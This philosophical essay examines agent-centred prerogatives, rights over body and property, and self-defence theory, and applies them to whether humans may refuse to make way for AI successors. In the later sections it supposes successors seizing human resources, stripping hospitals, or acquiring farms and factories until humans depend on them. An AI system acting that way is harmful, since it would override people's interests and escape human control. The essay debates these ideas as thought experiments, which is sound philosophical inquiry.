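The hybrid view's unwelcome results need not trouble Scheffler much, because he values the view mainly as a challenge to both consequentialists and defenders of ordinary morality. The less people like it, the harder they should look for a justification of restrictions. Humans who wanted to keep their homes would need such a justification, and the successors would have to have reason to accept it.

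## Deriving the permission from rights over one's own body and property

In Sobel's example, Joe can justify keeping his kidney by saying that it is his. He doesn't have to claim that losing it would be worse for him than death would be for Sally. The same kind of right explains why Sally may not kidnap him and take it, and why he may not take one of hers. Some philosophers who accept both prerogatives and restrictions think that both come from the rights each of us has over our own body and property.

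If so, Kagan's argument about the rich uncle fails, because your permission to refuse no longer depends only on how much you would lose. It also depends on what belongs to you, which includes your savings but not your uncle's life. Likewise, humans could keep their own dam but would have to leave the successors' dam alone, and we wouldn't need to find a value of M that gave this result. Scheffler's no-harm prerogative has the same result, but it adds a ban on harming that needs its own justification.

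### Woollard's argument from belonging

In *If This Is My Body*, Fiona Woollard (2013) imagines that a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital. He sees a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he wouldn't reach the hospital in time. Most people think he may drive on. In a second case, the boulder is blocking Bob's road, and he can get past only by pushing it down a slope, where it will kill Victor. Most people think he may not push it, although each man stands to lose the same as in the first case.

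Woollard's explanation is that Bob's body and car belong to him, and Victor's body belongs to Victor. If other people were allowed to use your body whenever they would gain more than you would lose, it would be common property.

She argues that for something to belong to you, you need two kinds of protection, which correspond to two rights that the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré found in ownership. The right to possess a thing means that other people may not take or damage it without your consent. The right to use it protects you from having to use it for other people whenever that would make the world better. Neither protection is absolute. If a stranger has a heart attack in front of you, you must drive him to hospital, even if this damages your car.

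Woollard thinks belonging requires a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Her reason is that without one, other people would have to protect your body from harm as well as avoid harming it. They would have to use their bodies to protect yours, and you would have to use yours to protect theirs, so nobody would have much control over their own. She credits the philosopher Warren Quinn with an earlier argument from ownership, but thinks he never explained why the line should fall between doing and allowing.

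On her account, ownership also helps determine whether someone does harm or merely allows it. Suppose a parked car stands between Victor and the boulder, and Bob drives it away. He merely allows Victor to die if the car is his own, but he kills Victor if the car is Victor's. The same reasoning applies to the successors who have always drawn their power from a dam that humans run. Humans who switch off the supply stop helping if the dam belongs to humans, but they kill if it belongs to the successors. Woollard discusses a similar case, in which the interest on your savings has been feeding a poor village for more than a year. If you stop the payments, you only allow harm, but you may owe the villagers proper notice. Humans might at least owe the successors time to build a dam of their own.

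*I, Me, Mine* (Woollard 2016) defends the claim that our bodies belong to us in this sense. Woollard points out that you act on the world through your body, that the world acts on you mainly through it, and that its condition is a large part of how well your life is going. She thinks it disrespectful to treat this relationship as if it didn't matter. She also argues that people can't seriously commit themselves to a project if they might have to abandon it at any moment for the greater good. A review of her 2015 book, *Doing and Allowing Harm*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that she also considers taking the claim that our bodies belong to us as basic, or defending it by the good results of letting people make long-term plans.

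These facts about bodies aren't claims about what morality permits, so Woollard isn't just restating the permission. But a consequentialist can accept all of them and conclude only that losing control of your body is a serious loss that should count in the total. The defence that appeals to good results would work only while the results were good, and they might not be if successors could make better plans and carry out more of them.

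The argument about commitment works best against ongoing demands. Woollard accepts that we may have to make large sacrifices in emergencies that involve us personally, since these are rare, but not equally large ones for distant poverty, where the need never ends. A request to have fewer children, made once and well in advance, would still let people plan most of their lives.

### A right not to be forced

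People often defend a refusal by saying that nobody has the right to make them do it. Kagan had already answered Heyd that you can have a duty to make a sacrifice that society would be wrong to impose on you. Muñoz generalises this point in *From Rights to Prerogatives*. A right against interference restricts what other people may do, but has no bearing on whether your own choice is wrong. Suppose we all promise the members of a sect that we won't stop them from feeding their children a harmful herb. They now have a right against our interference, but feeding the herb to their children is still wrong. You can also have a permission without such a right. Suppose I tell you that you may have my treasure if you can find it. I can't complain when you dig it up, but I don't have to hand it over.

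So humans might have a right that nobody sterilise them, and still do wrong by having human children when they could have made way.

A sacrifice also isn't optional merely because nobody has a right to it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe seems to have thought that we may do less than the best as long as we violate no one's rights. Muñoz replies that dumping sludge on the moon would violate no one's rights, because nobody owns it, but it would be wrong to ruin something so lovely. In the making-way case, successors who never exist have no rights for humans to violate. But Muñoz observes that it is arguably wrong to create one person when you could have created a different and far happier one, even though this wrongs nobody. If that is true of two human children, Shiller can say the same about a human child and an artificial one.

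Woollard has a partial answer, because she understands the right to use your body as protecting you from moral demands as well as from force. But then she needs to explain why owning something should protect you from moral demands. If you own a knife, the state normally can't legally order you to lend it to whoever needs it most, but you may still have a moral duty to lend it. She relies on Shiffrin's view that a moral requirement is comparable to other interference with your freedom, because it deprives you of the chance to choose without giving up something you could reasonably expect to keep. A consequentialist who was unpersuaded by Shiffrin's defence of autonomy will be unpersuaded by this too. Muñoz also points out that if "a right to keep your kidney" just means that you may keep it, citing the right only restates the permission.

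### The self-constraint argument

Muñoz thinks that a right can explain the permission only if it bears on your own choice to make the sacrifice. It would therefore have to be a right that you hold against yourself. Kagan examined this idea in *The Limits of Morality*, under the name of the self-constraint argument, and Muñoz sets it out with an example. Amanda can save Bert, a stranger, only by crushing her own arm. If the arm belonged to somebody else, she would need that person's consent. Suppose she has the same right against herself:

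1. Amanda holds a right against herself to have her arm left unharmed.
2. Given that right, crushing the arm is wrong unless she consents to it.
3. She withholds her consent.
4. You are always permitted not to do what would be wrong.

She may therefore refuse to crush her arm. If she is willing to lose it, her consent waives her right, and she may save Bert. So she seems free to do either.

Many philosophers would reject the first premise. Muñoz (2019), in *What We Owe to Ourselves*, discusses an objection that Marcus Singer made in 1959. Singer argued that whoever holds a right can release the other person from the duty, so if you owed yourself a duty, you could release yourself from it, which he thought nobody can do. But people do seem to release themselves from some obligations. A student who is obliged to sit an exam can release himself by dropping the class, though he remains obliged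 until he does. Rights against yourself also wouldn't make it wrong to poke yourself in the eye, because you consent to what you decide to do.

Kagan objects to a later step. He suggests that consent can cancel a right because whatever is offensive about violating the right is missing when the person affected is a willing partner. But Amanda is always a willing partner when she decides to crush her own arm. Her right can't protect her from herself, because it could never make her decision to crush the arm wrong.

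Muñoz has another objection, which he calls the wrongness problem. Suppose that Amanda keeps her arm. According to the argument, she may do so because crushing it without her consent would have been wrong. The argument therefore permits her to refuse only by implying that the sacrifice would have been wrong. But saving Bert would have been permissible and admirable. On this argument, a couple unwilling to raise an artificial child would likewise have to say that it would have been wrong for them to raise one. A prerogative is supposed to let them refuse without condemning the alternative.

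### Muñoz's repair

Muñoz keeps the right but denies that it makes the sacrifice wrong. Amanda's right disappears as soon as she decides to crush her arm. He calls such rights finkish, a term philosophers use for things like a live wire with a device that cuts the current whenever someone touches it. He argues that a finkish right can't be a reason against the sacrifice because it applies only if she decides not to make the sacrifice, and she can't take that decision for granted while she is still making up her mind.

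But Amanda may also have to defend her decision to others. Her right still holds after she has decided, so if someone asks how she could let Bert die, she can answer that it is her arm and she isn't willing to lose it. She doesn't have to claim that her arm matters more than Bert's life. If she had refused to crush a stranger's arm to save Bert, she could likewise explain that the arm was the stranger's, without claiming that it mattered more than Bert's life.

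This gives Amanda a permission without a duty, as Hurka and Shubert's permissive factor does. Muñoz can also explain where the permission comes from, which Lazar had asked about that factor. If a large enough good can outweigh the right, the account passes all three of Kagan's tests. It also avoids the symmetry condition, because other people have the same kind of right that lets Amanda keep her own arm, so she may not crush theirs.

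Kevin Dorst and Oli Rawle objected with another example. Behind a door are some treasure and a bomb that would normally kill anyone who went in, but the bomb detects you and switches itself off whenever you come near. It would be silly to refuse to fetch the treasure because of the bomb. Dorst and Rawle asked why Amanda's right is any better as a defence, since it also disappears just when it would matter.

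Muñoz answers that a bomb matters only because of what it might do, and this one will do nothing to you. Rights, like promises, matter in themselves and not just for their results. He recognises that consequentialists therefore can't use his argument, even if they count rights violations as bad outcomes. He can show how a believer in rights might explain prerogatives, but he can't use that explanation against Kagan, who rejects restrictions as well as limits on sacrifice.

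A second difficulty concerns rights that you have a duty to waive. Suppose you have promised to give blood if Frieda needs it during her operation. If she does, the nurse still may not take your blood without your consent, but you would be wrong to refuse. So having a right that you haven't waived isn't always a good defence for refusing. Muñoz says that refusing is wrong in this case because of the promise. But the greater good also seems to be a strong reason to waive your rights, and he has to explain why it doesn't oblige Amanda to waive hers.

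He answers that she would need another right against herself, a right that she keep her right over her arm. She would then need a further right to keep that one, and so on without end. He admits that this sounds extravagant, but offers some evidence for such rights. If the state took away your ownership of your bicycle but left it undamaged and let you ride it, the state would still seem to owe you compensation, perhaps because it violated your right not to lose a right.

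The bicycle example supports a right against the state, but it doesn't show that you may keep the bicycle when someone else needs it much more. To reach that conclusion, we would have to assume that we have the same rights against ourselves as against other people, and that these rights can defeat a demand to do what is best. Kagan originally asked why anything about Amanda should defeat that demand, and the same question applies to each further right. Muñoz doesn't claim to have settled the matter, but concludes that believers in prerogatives and restrictions must either defend rights against oneself or accept that the two have different sources.

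Lazar (2020) argues in *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options* that you own your interests and so have a say in whether they count for or against an act. Humans could then choose to let their interest in the dam count. But they would also have an interest in acquiring the successors' dam, so they would still need some other right to explain why they may keep their own dam but not seize the successors'.

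### The paradox of restrictions

If rights explain the permission, they also bring restrictions, which need their own defence. Suppose thieves are about to steal a kidney from each of five people, and you can stop them only by stealing one from a sixth. A restriction forbids you to steal it, even though doing so would mean fewer thefts. Scheffler finds this paradoxical.

He discusses an answer from the philosopher Philippa Foot. She thinks comparing outcomes makes sense when we are deciding how to be benevolent, but that justice limits what we may do out of benevolence. When justice forbids an act, we can no longer meaningfully ask whether the outcome would be better if someone did it. If she is right, a person who refuses to steal the sixth kidney isn't choosing the worse outcome.

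Scheffler doubts this for three reasons. First, we seem to understand the comparison well, and people who aren't consequentialists often describe a dilemma by saying that violating someone's rights would have better results. Second, we can be puzzled without comparing outcomes, just by seeing that there will be either one theft or five and that we would prefer none. Third, if the consequentialist's question had no clear meaning, it would be hard to explain why it troubles so many people who reject consequentialism, including Foot.

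According to Scheffler, a satisfying defence of restrictions could show either that they are compatible with maximizing rationality or that they express another kind of rationality that we also recognise. The appeal to ownership is best understood as a defence of the second kind. If you could take one person's kidney whenever this would stop thieves from taking the kidneys of five others, nobody's kidneys would be fully their own. The thieves would violate the rights of five people, but if morality permitted your theft, none of the six would have the authority that those rights protect. Woollard contrasts this with the case of rare trees, where you may destroy one to save several because a tree has no authority over itself and all that matters is how many survive.

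This explains why someone who valued that authority might want restrictions. It is less persuasive to someone who mainly wants to keep both kidneys, since they would be less likely to lose one if morality permitted the single theft. Scheffler later moved some way towards ordinary morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argued in 2004 that we can't treat one another as responsible agents without some distinction like the one between doing and allowing. But such a distinction could matter without forbidding you to do one harm to prevent five.

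Accepting restrictions benefits humans in the displacement case, since successors may no longer take what belongs to humans just because the successors would get more good out of it. But if successors have the same rights, humans may not destroy one group of successors even to stop other humans from destroying five.

### What humans own

Humans have the best claim to their own bodies and lives. On this view, nobody may kill or sterilise them to make room for successors. They may also refuse to bear or raise artificial children, because doing so would put their bodies and many years of their lives at someone else's service.

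However, making way might require much less than that. In Shiller's gradual version of replacement, many people would only have to refrain from having children. Woollard says that a moral demand intrudes on you when you must make some positive fact true of your body or belongings for another's sake, such as that your car is in the boulder's path. Not conceiving a child is hardly a positive fact, since almost anything else you do counts as not conceiving one. Woollard could reply that reproduction is one of the most important uses of a body, so a body you may not use for it is hardly yours. This is plausible if the demand is to have no children at all, but less so if it is to have one instead of three, since owners are often forbidden some particular use of their property. For example, someone who owns a house in a historic district may not be allowed to paint it as she likes.

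Owning your body also doesn't give you ownership of the people you make. In *I, Me, Mine*, Woollard considers the objection that if we own our bodies and whatever they produce, parents must own their children. She answers that each person's claim to their own body defeats their parents' claim to it. She applies the same principle to a sentient, self-conscious robot that has an idea of the life it would like to live, and concludes that the scientists who built it from privately owned materials don't own its body.

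This matters for successors whose minds run on machines in a warehouse. If a successor acts on the world through those machines, and the world acts on it through them, they may count as its body. The company that bought the machines could not then justify switching them off by saying that it owns them. But Woollard holds that needing a thing doesn't by itself make it yours, so a dam that belongs to humans doesn't become the successors' just because they would die without its electricity.

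Humans have a weaker claim to homes and dams than to their bodies. Woollard thinks our authority over external resources is less important and easier to override. How people acquired those resources also matters. Woollard distinguishes what belongs to you morally from what you own legally. If the law allowed only humans to own anything, a human's title deeds would be poor evidence that the successors had no moral claim to the land.

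The claim that the Earth is ours is even harder to defend. People build houses, but nobody made the ground under them, and some philosophers hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Once successors existed, it would be hard to explain why "everyone" meant only humans. Humans could reasonably say that they were here first, but this is a better reason for keeping a valley they farm than a desert they have never used. Woollard allows that an unclaimed natural resource can temporarily belong to whoever is obviously using it. If successors had settled the desert and were relying on its groundwater, this principle would protect them just as it protects the farmers.

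Most of space has no owner and no user, so humans who kept successors out of it couldn't defend themselves by saying that it was theirs. The successors might have no right to it either. But the polluter in Muñoz's example acts wrongly by spoiling the moon, even though this violates nobody's rights. If distant planets could support a great many happy lives, keeping them empty might be just as wrong. Humans could argue that letting the successors settle there would be dangerous or would require a great sacrifice, but that argument rests on what humans stand to lose, not on what they own.

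The claim is weakest when it concerns who will exist in the future. A couple who have a human child can say that their bodies are their own, but this gives them no right over the bodies of their neighbours or of people born in five hundred years. If the neighbours would rather raise an artificial child, their choice doesn't violate the couple's rights over their own bodies. If every other couple in the world made the same choice, humanity might end without anyone having taken anything that belonged to the couple who objected.

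## Accepting some permission to harm, and granting the same to AI

A right not to be killed would protect the uncle from his nephew. It would also seem to protect the falling man in an example of Nozick's. You are trapped at the bottom of a well, and the wind has blown a man down it. If he lands on you, he will live and you will die, and you can save yourself only by vaporising him with a ray gun. Many people think you may shoot, although the man has done nothing and killing him saves only one life.

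Kagan argued that prerogatives would also permit harming people, and he thought this a serious objection to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), several philosophers of self-defence now accept that prerogatives extend to harming, and use this to explain cases like the well. They then have to explain why the permission doesn't also cover killing an uncle for an inheritance.

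### The falling man and the violinist

Jonathan Quong has developed this view furthest. In the Public Ethics Radio interview *Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), he said that the falling man keeps his rights, but that morality must leave each of us some room to value our own life beyond its impartial weight. You may therefore infringe the man's right if you would otherwise die or suffer serious harm. Quong says the same about a careful driver whose car skids on ice towards a pedestrian. The pedestrian may kill the driver, who has done no wrong either, and the driver may fight back, because both have this prerogative.

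Others explain the well example without a prerogative. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that because the man has no right to kill you, he would violate your right by landing on you, and so he has no right not to be killed. Her critics reply that a falling stone would then violate your rights too. Michael Otsuka thinks that the man is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander is, and that you may not shoot him. The example supports Quong's view only if you may shoot the man and he still has his right not to be killed.

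Quong admitted in 2009 that saving one life, even your own, doesn't seem important enough to justify infringing another person's right not to be killed. He later offered a further argument from another of Thomson's examples. Music lovers connect an unconscious violinist to your circulation without asking, and he will die unless he stays connected for nine months. Nearly everyone thinks you may unplug yourself. Quong thinks this is partly because you may give your own interests extra weight, even when that means serious harm to someone who has forfeited no rights.

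Steinhoff (2016), in *Quong on Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, objects that the violinist never had a right to stay connected. Quong believes that people who infringe a right owe compensation, but Steinhoff points out that no Western court would make you compensate the violinist's dependants for disconnecting him. Steinhoff adds that people can lack or lose a right without doing anything to forfeit it. He seems right about the violinist, but the falling man is a better example for Quong because he isn't using anything of yours.

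### Making harm count for more

One way to protect the uncle is to treat harming as worse than allowing harm, while giving your own interests the same extra weight in both cases. Suppose a loss you inflict counts D times as heavily as one you merely allow. To avoid losing a given amount yourself, you may then allow others to lose up to M times that amount, but you may inflict a loss of only up to M ÷ D times that amount. If M is 40 and D is 100, humans may still keep their own dam, but to gain a second dam worth 10, they may inflict a loss of at most 4. The nephew may kill only if the money matters at least two and a half times as much to him as his uncle's life does to his uncle.

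The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with other numbers. Suppose you may intentionally kill an innocent person only to save at least 100 others, and your permission to save yourself is as strong as your duty to save ten people. Your own survival could then never justify the killing by itself, but it could help justify it. You might be allowed to kill to save 90 people if you were one of them.

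Kagan asked in 1984 why your losses should weigh against a duty to help but not against a duty not to harm. On this view, they weigh against both, but the duty not to harm is harder to outweigh. That extra weight still needs the independent reason against harming that Kagan demanded in *The Limits of Morality*.

Another problem is that any weights that permit you to kill the falling man also permit you to kill a bystander, since in both cases one innocent person dies so that you can live. If M is 40 and D is 100, you may not shoot the falling man, because his life matters as much to him as yours does to you. If you reduce D to 40, you may shoot him, but you may also grab a passer-by and use her as a shield against a bullet.

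### A bar on using people

Quong's solution is to forbid using people as means. *The Scope of the Means Principle*, a response to his 2020 book *The Morality of Defensive Force*, sets out his rule. Under this rule, it is wrong to harm someone in pursuit of an aim if this involves using their body, or anything else to which they have a prior claim, unless they have consented or have a duty to suffer the harm. The test for whether you are using someone is whether your act could succeed if they and their property weren't there. You may shoot the falling man because you would be perfectly safe if he weren't there, whereas shielding yourself with the passer-by requires their presence and so uses them.

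The uncle is safe too, since without him and his money there would be nothing to inherit. But suppose he plans to leave the money to your cousin, and to you only if your cousin dies first. Your cousin doesn't own the money yet, and you would get it if your cousin weren't there, so killing him doesn't count as using him. Quong can still forbid you to kill your cousin for $10,000, because he limits the permission to cases where you face death or serious harm. But if you needed the money for a life-saving operation, his view would seem to let you poison your cousin. Quong would need some further principle to avoid this.

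People who get in your way raise a similar problem. If you are running from a murderer and someone is blocking a narrow bridge, you would be better off without them, but most people think you may not push them into the river. Quong answers that they have a claim to the space they occupy, so by pushing them off you would be using something of theirs. He may be right, but his answer depends on a theory of who is entitled to what.

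In the interview, Quong introduces the rule because the permission would otherwise be far too broad, and he mentions that everyone he has asked thinks it wrong to use a bystander as a shield. This might suggest that he fitted the rule to the verdicts he wanted, but he also gives a reason for it. When you shoot the falling man, you keep only what you would have had without him, whereas using the passer-by's body as a shield gives you something you would otherwise lack. Someone who believes that other people aren't there for our use therefore has a reason to object to the shield in particular.

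That reason is harder to derive from rights than Quong supposes. In a case from *The Scope of the Means Principle*, a runaway trolley is about to paralyse five people, and Billy is sliding on ice into its path. His body would slow the trolley and save the five, but he would be paralysed. Sarah could easily pull him back, but she lets him slide so that the trolley will hit him. This seems as bad as pushing him. On Quong's view, however, failing to help someone counts as using them only if they had a right to be helped. Billy doesn't seem to have one, since if a second trolley had been threatening him and Sarah could stop only one, she would have been free to save the five instead. The wrong of using Billy therefore seems partly basic. That doesn't make the bar arbitrary, but it won't persuade a consequentialist, who thinks Sarah should let Billy slide.

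In another version, Sarah would lose an arm by saving Billy, so she doesn't have to save him. She is willing to lose it, but decides not to save him when she realises that his body could save the five. According to the paper, she still acts wrongly. If so, the permission to keep a dam may depend on why humans keep it. They might be permitted to let successors die because giving up the dam would be too great a sacrifice, but not in order to salvage their processors.

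### Frowe's argument against prerogatives

The philosopher Helen Frowe agrees with Kagan that a prerogative would have to apply to harming as well as to failing to help, but her conclusion differs from Quong's. She told Daniel Rhodes in an interview that she thinks the arguments for a prerogative to harm fail, and that this gives us good reason to doubt that prerogatives justify failing to save people either.

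Frowe still thinks you may refuse some sacrifices. On her view, a duty to rescue is a duty to make yourself useful to others, and it has limits because people aren't tools for the greater good. You must save a drowning stranger even if you will break your arm, but not if you will lose a leg. If you can save either both of Alice's legs or one of Ben's, you should save Alice's. But if the one leg is your own, you may save it instead, since Alice has no claim that you make yourself useful by giving up a leg. In *Help!*, her 2026 book on rescue, Frowe presents this as an agent-neutral account, which doesn't rely on a permission to care more about yourself.

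This avoids the uncle problem, because refusing to be useful gives you no reason to think you may kill. But it comes close to Lazar's claim that a person is more than a site for value, so a consequentialist will have the same doubts about it. Like the appeal to ownership, it would also better justify a couple's refusal to raise artificial children than humans' keeping a spare power station.

### Successors with prerogatives of their own

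Scheffler bases the prerogative on the fact that people have a personal point of view, and successors who cared about their own projects would have one too. Designers might instead create a successor that cared only about everyone's well-being and had no special concern for itself. Scheffler's reason for a prerogative wouldn't apply to it, but it would have little use for the permission, since it would only want to do what was best, which the hybrid view always allows.

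Opponents of succession sometimes say that people may defend their place in the universe, and pursue goals simply because they have them, without an impartial justification. AI successors could say the same about themselves, and so could the engineers who wanted to build them.

If M is 40, a pure-cost prerogative would let successors inflict a loss of 400 on humans for a gain of 10. They could, for example, strip the copper from every human hospital because that was slightly cheaper than mining more. The world would be 390 worse off, so no consequentialist would approve. But if humans insisted on a smaller M to forbid this, they would have to give up their own dam.

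They might prefer a larger M for humans than for successors, but a reason that successors would have to accept is hard to think of. If M increases with how much someone stands to lose, successors may often have the larger M. Being human can't justify a larger M for humans unless being a successor equally justifies a larger M for successors.

The table applies four rules to both parties. Under the second rule, M is 40 and harm you inflict counts 100 times as heavily as harm you allow.

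| Rule | Inflict a loss of 400 to gain 10 | Inflict a loss of 10 to gain 400 | Keep something worth 10 to you and 400 to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure-cost prerogative | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Extra weight for harm | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| No-harm prerogative | Forbidden | Permitted if no act is better | Permitted |
| Rights over body and property | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless so large a gain overrides the right | Permitted |

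Three of the rules protect the hospitals, but the middle column matters more to humans. Shiller's successors get more well-being from the same resources, so they will usually be the ones who could gain 400 by taking something worth 10. A rule that treats both sides alike can therefore still favour the side that gains more from a resource such as a dam.

The extra weight for harm is a surprisingly weak defence for humans. If successors seize a dam worth 10 to humans, the human loss is multiplied by 100 and counts as 1,000. The successors' gain of 400 is multiplied by 40 and counts as 16,000, so they may seize it. If they couldn't give their own interests extra weight when harming others, their gain would count as only 400, and they would have to leave the dam alone. Humans therefore have a strong interest in denying that prerogatives extend to harm, even though they would lose their own permission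 to harm others.

Scheffler's (1994) no-harm prerogative denies this, but it still permits successors to take the dam if that is the best thing they could do. Only rights would protect humans in that case. If Muñoz is correct that prerogatives and restrictions could both come from rights, the same rights would give both the permission and the protection. A successor that claimed the right to keep its own dam would have to recognise the same right in humans.

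Quong's bar on using people would also stop successors from taking a dam that rightfully belonged to humans. But it might protect humans less than it protects people from one another. Successors would probably have little use for human bodies, and the greater danger is that humans would be in their way. Suppose a river that nobody owns can supply either a human town or the cooling system that keeps a colony of successors alive. Each side would be fine if the other weren't there, so neither would be using the other by killing it. Quong's view seems to permit each side to kill the other and to fight back. The outcome would then depend on which side was stronger. To rule out the fighting, one would have to show that somebody already had a claim to the water.

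Humans may find the last column the hardest to accept. Suppose successors own the only factory that can make a certain medicine. They would lose 10 by supplying it, and humans will lose 400 without it. All four rules let the successors refuse, just as they let humans keep the dam. The successors could reach this position without seizing anything, by buying farms and factories from willing sellers until humans depended on them for almost everything. A consequentialist could tell them to hand over the medicine, but humans who had relied on any of these rules to keep the dam could do so only if successors owed their makers more than they owed a stranger.

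## Whether humanity as a whole can hold the permission

The examples about the dam treated humanity as one person who would lose 10 units by giving up the dam. But the prerogative was Scheffler's answer to a problem about individuals, and billions of people don't share one set of interests or make one decision. In a note on the title of *Prerogatives Without Restrictions*, Scheffler explains that each agent has a single prerogative, so a group of agents has prerogatives, in the plural. He was only explaining the plural in his title, and he didn't discuss whether a group could itself be an agent. Still, the simplest view is that humanity's permission to refuse is just everyone's individual permission added together.

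### Adding up individual permissions

Suppose ten people own the dam jointly, and each would lose 1 unit by giving it up. The successors will lose 400 if the ten keep it, and M is 40. If we treat the owners as one person, they may keep the dam, since their loss of 10 counts as 400. But suppose one of them, Ana, has the casting vote. Her multiplier applies only to her own interests, so her loss of 1 counts as 40. Keeping the dam would deprive the successors of 400 and spare the other nine owners a loss of 9, for a net loss to others of 391. Since 391 is more than 40, Ana must vote to hand the dam over, as must any other owner with the casting vote.

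The result changes if the dam consists of ten separate turbines, each worth 1 to its owner and 40 to the successors. Each owner is permitted to keep their own turbine, so together they are permitted to keep all ten. Individual permissions add up to a group permission when each person can decide about their own share, but they might not when a single decision determines what happens to every share.

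Decisions about children are more like the turbine example. (A couple is already a small group, but each partner can decide whether to become a parent.) If every couple may have a human child and enough do, humanity continues without anyone using a permission to continue humanity. A minister who had to decide for everyone would instead be like the bystander who can rescue either you or two strangers. She would have little to lose herself and would have to count everyone else's losses equally.

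### What living people would lose

Nobody dies early in the replacement that Shiller proposes, and it could take many generations. It could therefore make living people worse off only by affecting the lives they lead in the meantime.

The clearest loss is not having a human child. People who long for one may have planned their lives around it, and their own parents may long for grandchildren. This is a loss to the agent on any plausible account, but people who don't want children, or whose children have grown up, would not suffer it. A gradual decline would also spare most people the worst of it. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half as large as the last, and couples would lose only the further children they wanted. Starting from eight billion people, about a thousand would remain after 23 halvings, which would take more than six hundred years.

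Some people also have projects that need a human future. McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, credits the philosopher Charles Taylor with observing that people normally want their culture to flourish long after they die, and may want this for its own sake. A composer, for example, might write for the choirs of two centuries from now. If well-being consists only of experiences, the end of human choirs harms her only if she expects it. On Kagan's account of cost, she loses more, because she can no longer promote something she has an interest in. Successors could reduce the loss by singing the music themselves, so the projects most at risk are those that need human beings in particular.

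Attachment to the species is harder to count. Shiller calls it understandable but doubts that it has any weighty justification. Grief at the thought of the last human certainly makes whoever feels it worse off. But a bare wish for humans to exist in the year 3000 may not be part of anyone's interests. You can hope that a stranger you met on holiday recovers from an illness, and be no worse off if he dies without your knowing. If every wish about the world counted as an interest, the prerogative would let people give their wishes about the future 40 times as much weight, including an engineer's wish for successors to humanity.

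Any appeal to a loss that depends on humanity's ending faces a further difficulty, because one couple's choice hardly ever decides whether humanity ends. If most other couples have human children, a couple who raise an artificial child give up their own human child but not the human future. If nearly everyone else makes way, having one human child won't save the choirs. Either way, the couple's refusal wouldn't prevent the loss of the human future, so that loss can't justify refusing. The composer's loss is a reason against making way only if humanity can make the decision together.

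### Whether humanity can refuse as one agent

Some groups make decisions together. When Goodin (1988) asks in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* what "we" may do to foreigners, he means a community acting through its sovereign representatives. Humanity has no such representatives, and no procedure by which eight billion people could agree to accept or refuse replacement.

A group might have a point of view without a government. According to McMahan, a nation exists only if most of its adult members see themselves as a distinct group and consider membership part of who they are. He doubts that humanity as a whole could replace the nation in this role, partly because a group's sense of identity may depend on a contrast with outsiders. AI successors would be the outsiders that humanity has lacked, so their arrival might make humans feel more like one people.

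Even then, humanity wouldn't have the personal point of view on which Scheffler's argument relies. When we say that a nation cares about its language, we usually mean that many of its members do, and their own prerogatives already cover that concern. Giving the nation a multiplier as well would count their concern twice. The same reasoning would also give a shipping company a multiplier on top of its shareholders' own. And if humanity's end left no human being worse off, it is hard to see who would have borne the loss.

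More plausibly, people can authorise someone to refuse for them. Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, argues that soldiers can act on citizens' duties to protect their own families. He holds that a person's reasons arising from a relationship can pass to someone else only if that person authorises the other to act on them and the other accepts. The ten owners might similarly appoint a manager to count each owner's loss 40 times, and the manager could then keep the dam.

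The manager gives no owner more weight than that owner could have claimed for a separate turbine. This responds to the objection that ten people can't strengthen their claim against the successors just by agreeing to act together. It would also be odd if the owners lost their permission because of how someone had built the dam.

A government could therefore refuse on behalf of citizens who had authorised it to, but not on behalf of people who would rather make way. If 60 per cent of voters wanted to refuse, their vote might settle what happens to a public dam. But they couldn't appeal to a prerogative to settle the family plans of the other 40 per cent, because a prerogative leaves each person free to make the sacrifice. A law against raising artificial children would need some other justification. Similarly, a majority that wanted to make way couldn't give up the minority's permission to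 refuse.

### Siding with our own kind

Perhaps people may give extra weight to other humans as well as to themselves. If Ana could give all ten owners' losses 40 times their normal weight, she could vote to keep the dam. Most people think you may favour your family to some extent, so the question is whether a species is enough like a family to justify similar favouritism.

Bernard Williams, whose complaint about integrity was Scheffler's starting point, argued in "The Human Prejudice" that humans may side with humans. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) explains and defends his argument. Williams denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. Humans are important to humans, and he thought that this was enough. He thought the view that only rationality or sentience matters was no better grounded, because its defenders can't appeal to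 a cosmic point of view either.

Williams then imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. He compared humans who resisted them to a people defending its culture against a group that wanted to dominate or assimilate it. Such humans would be acting out of loyalty to their species, which he regarded as an ethical idea we already have.

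The comparison supports resisting forced displacement more strongly than it supports refusing peaceful replacement. The aliens impose something on living people, whereas peaceful replacement is more like the decline of a language whose speakers choose to raise their children in another. People who love the old language may teach it to their own children, but neighbours who choose differently aren't attacking them.

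Julian Savulescu, whose principle about selecting children Shiller extended to artificial ones, replied that loyalty to a species is no better than racism. Williams had distinguished the two because racists usually offer reasons, such as supposed differences in intelligence, that turn out to be rationalisations, while people who favour humans don't usually look for a further reason. Savulescu answered that racists could stop offering reasons too. He argued that being human is just a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom, neither of which has any moral importance. He thought we wouldn't much care if we discovered that half the population was made of silicon.

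Grau agrees about the silicon people but rejects the conclusion drawn from them. He says the idea of humanity that matters to us is older than genetics and would include these people. This is a good answer to the charge that species loyalty is arbitrary, but it makes that loyalty less useful as an argument against succession. If people made of silicon can count as human because they have always lived among us as people, then an artificial child with human parents might count as human too. Loyalty to humanity would then give a couple no reason to prefer a biological child.

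Savulescu also suggested that self-interest could make it rational to resist the aliens even if morality required us to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams wanted to know whether a moral view could justify resistance. A believer in prerogatives could answer that morality itself permits people to act on self-interest. But that answer depends on what each person would lose, so it appeals to individual permissions rather than loyalty to the species. Unlike Williams, the philosopher Peter Singer said that we should side with whoever is right, even against our own species.

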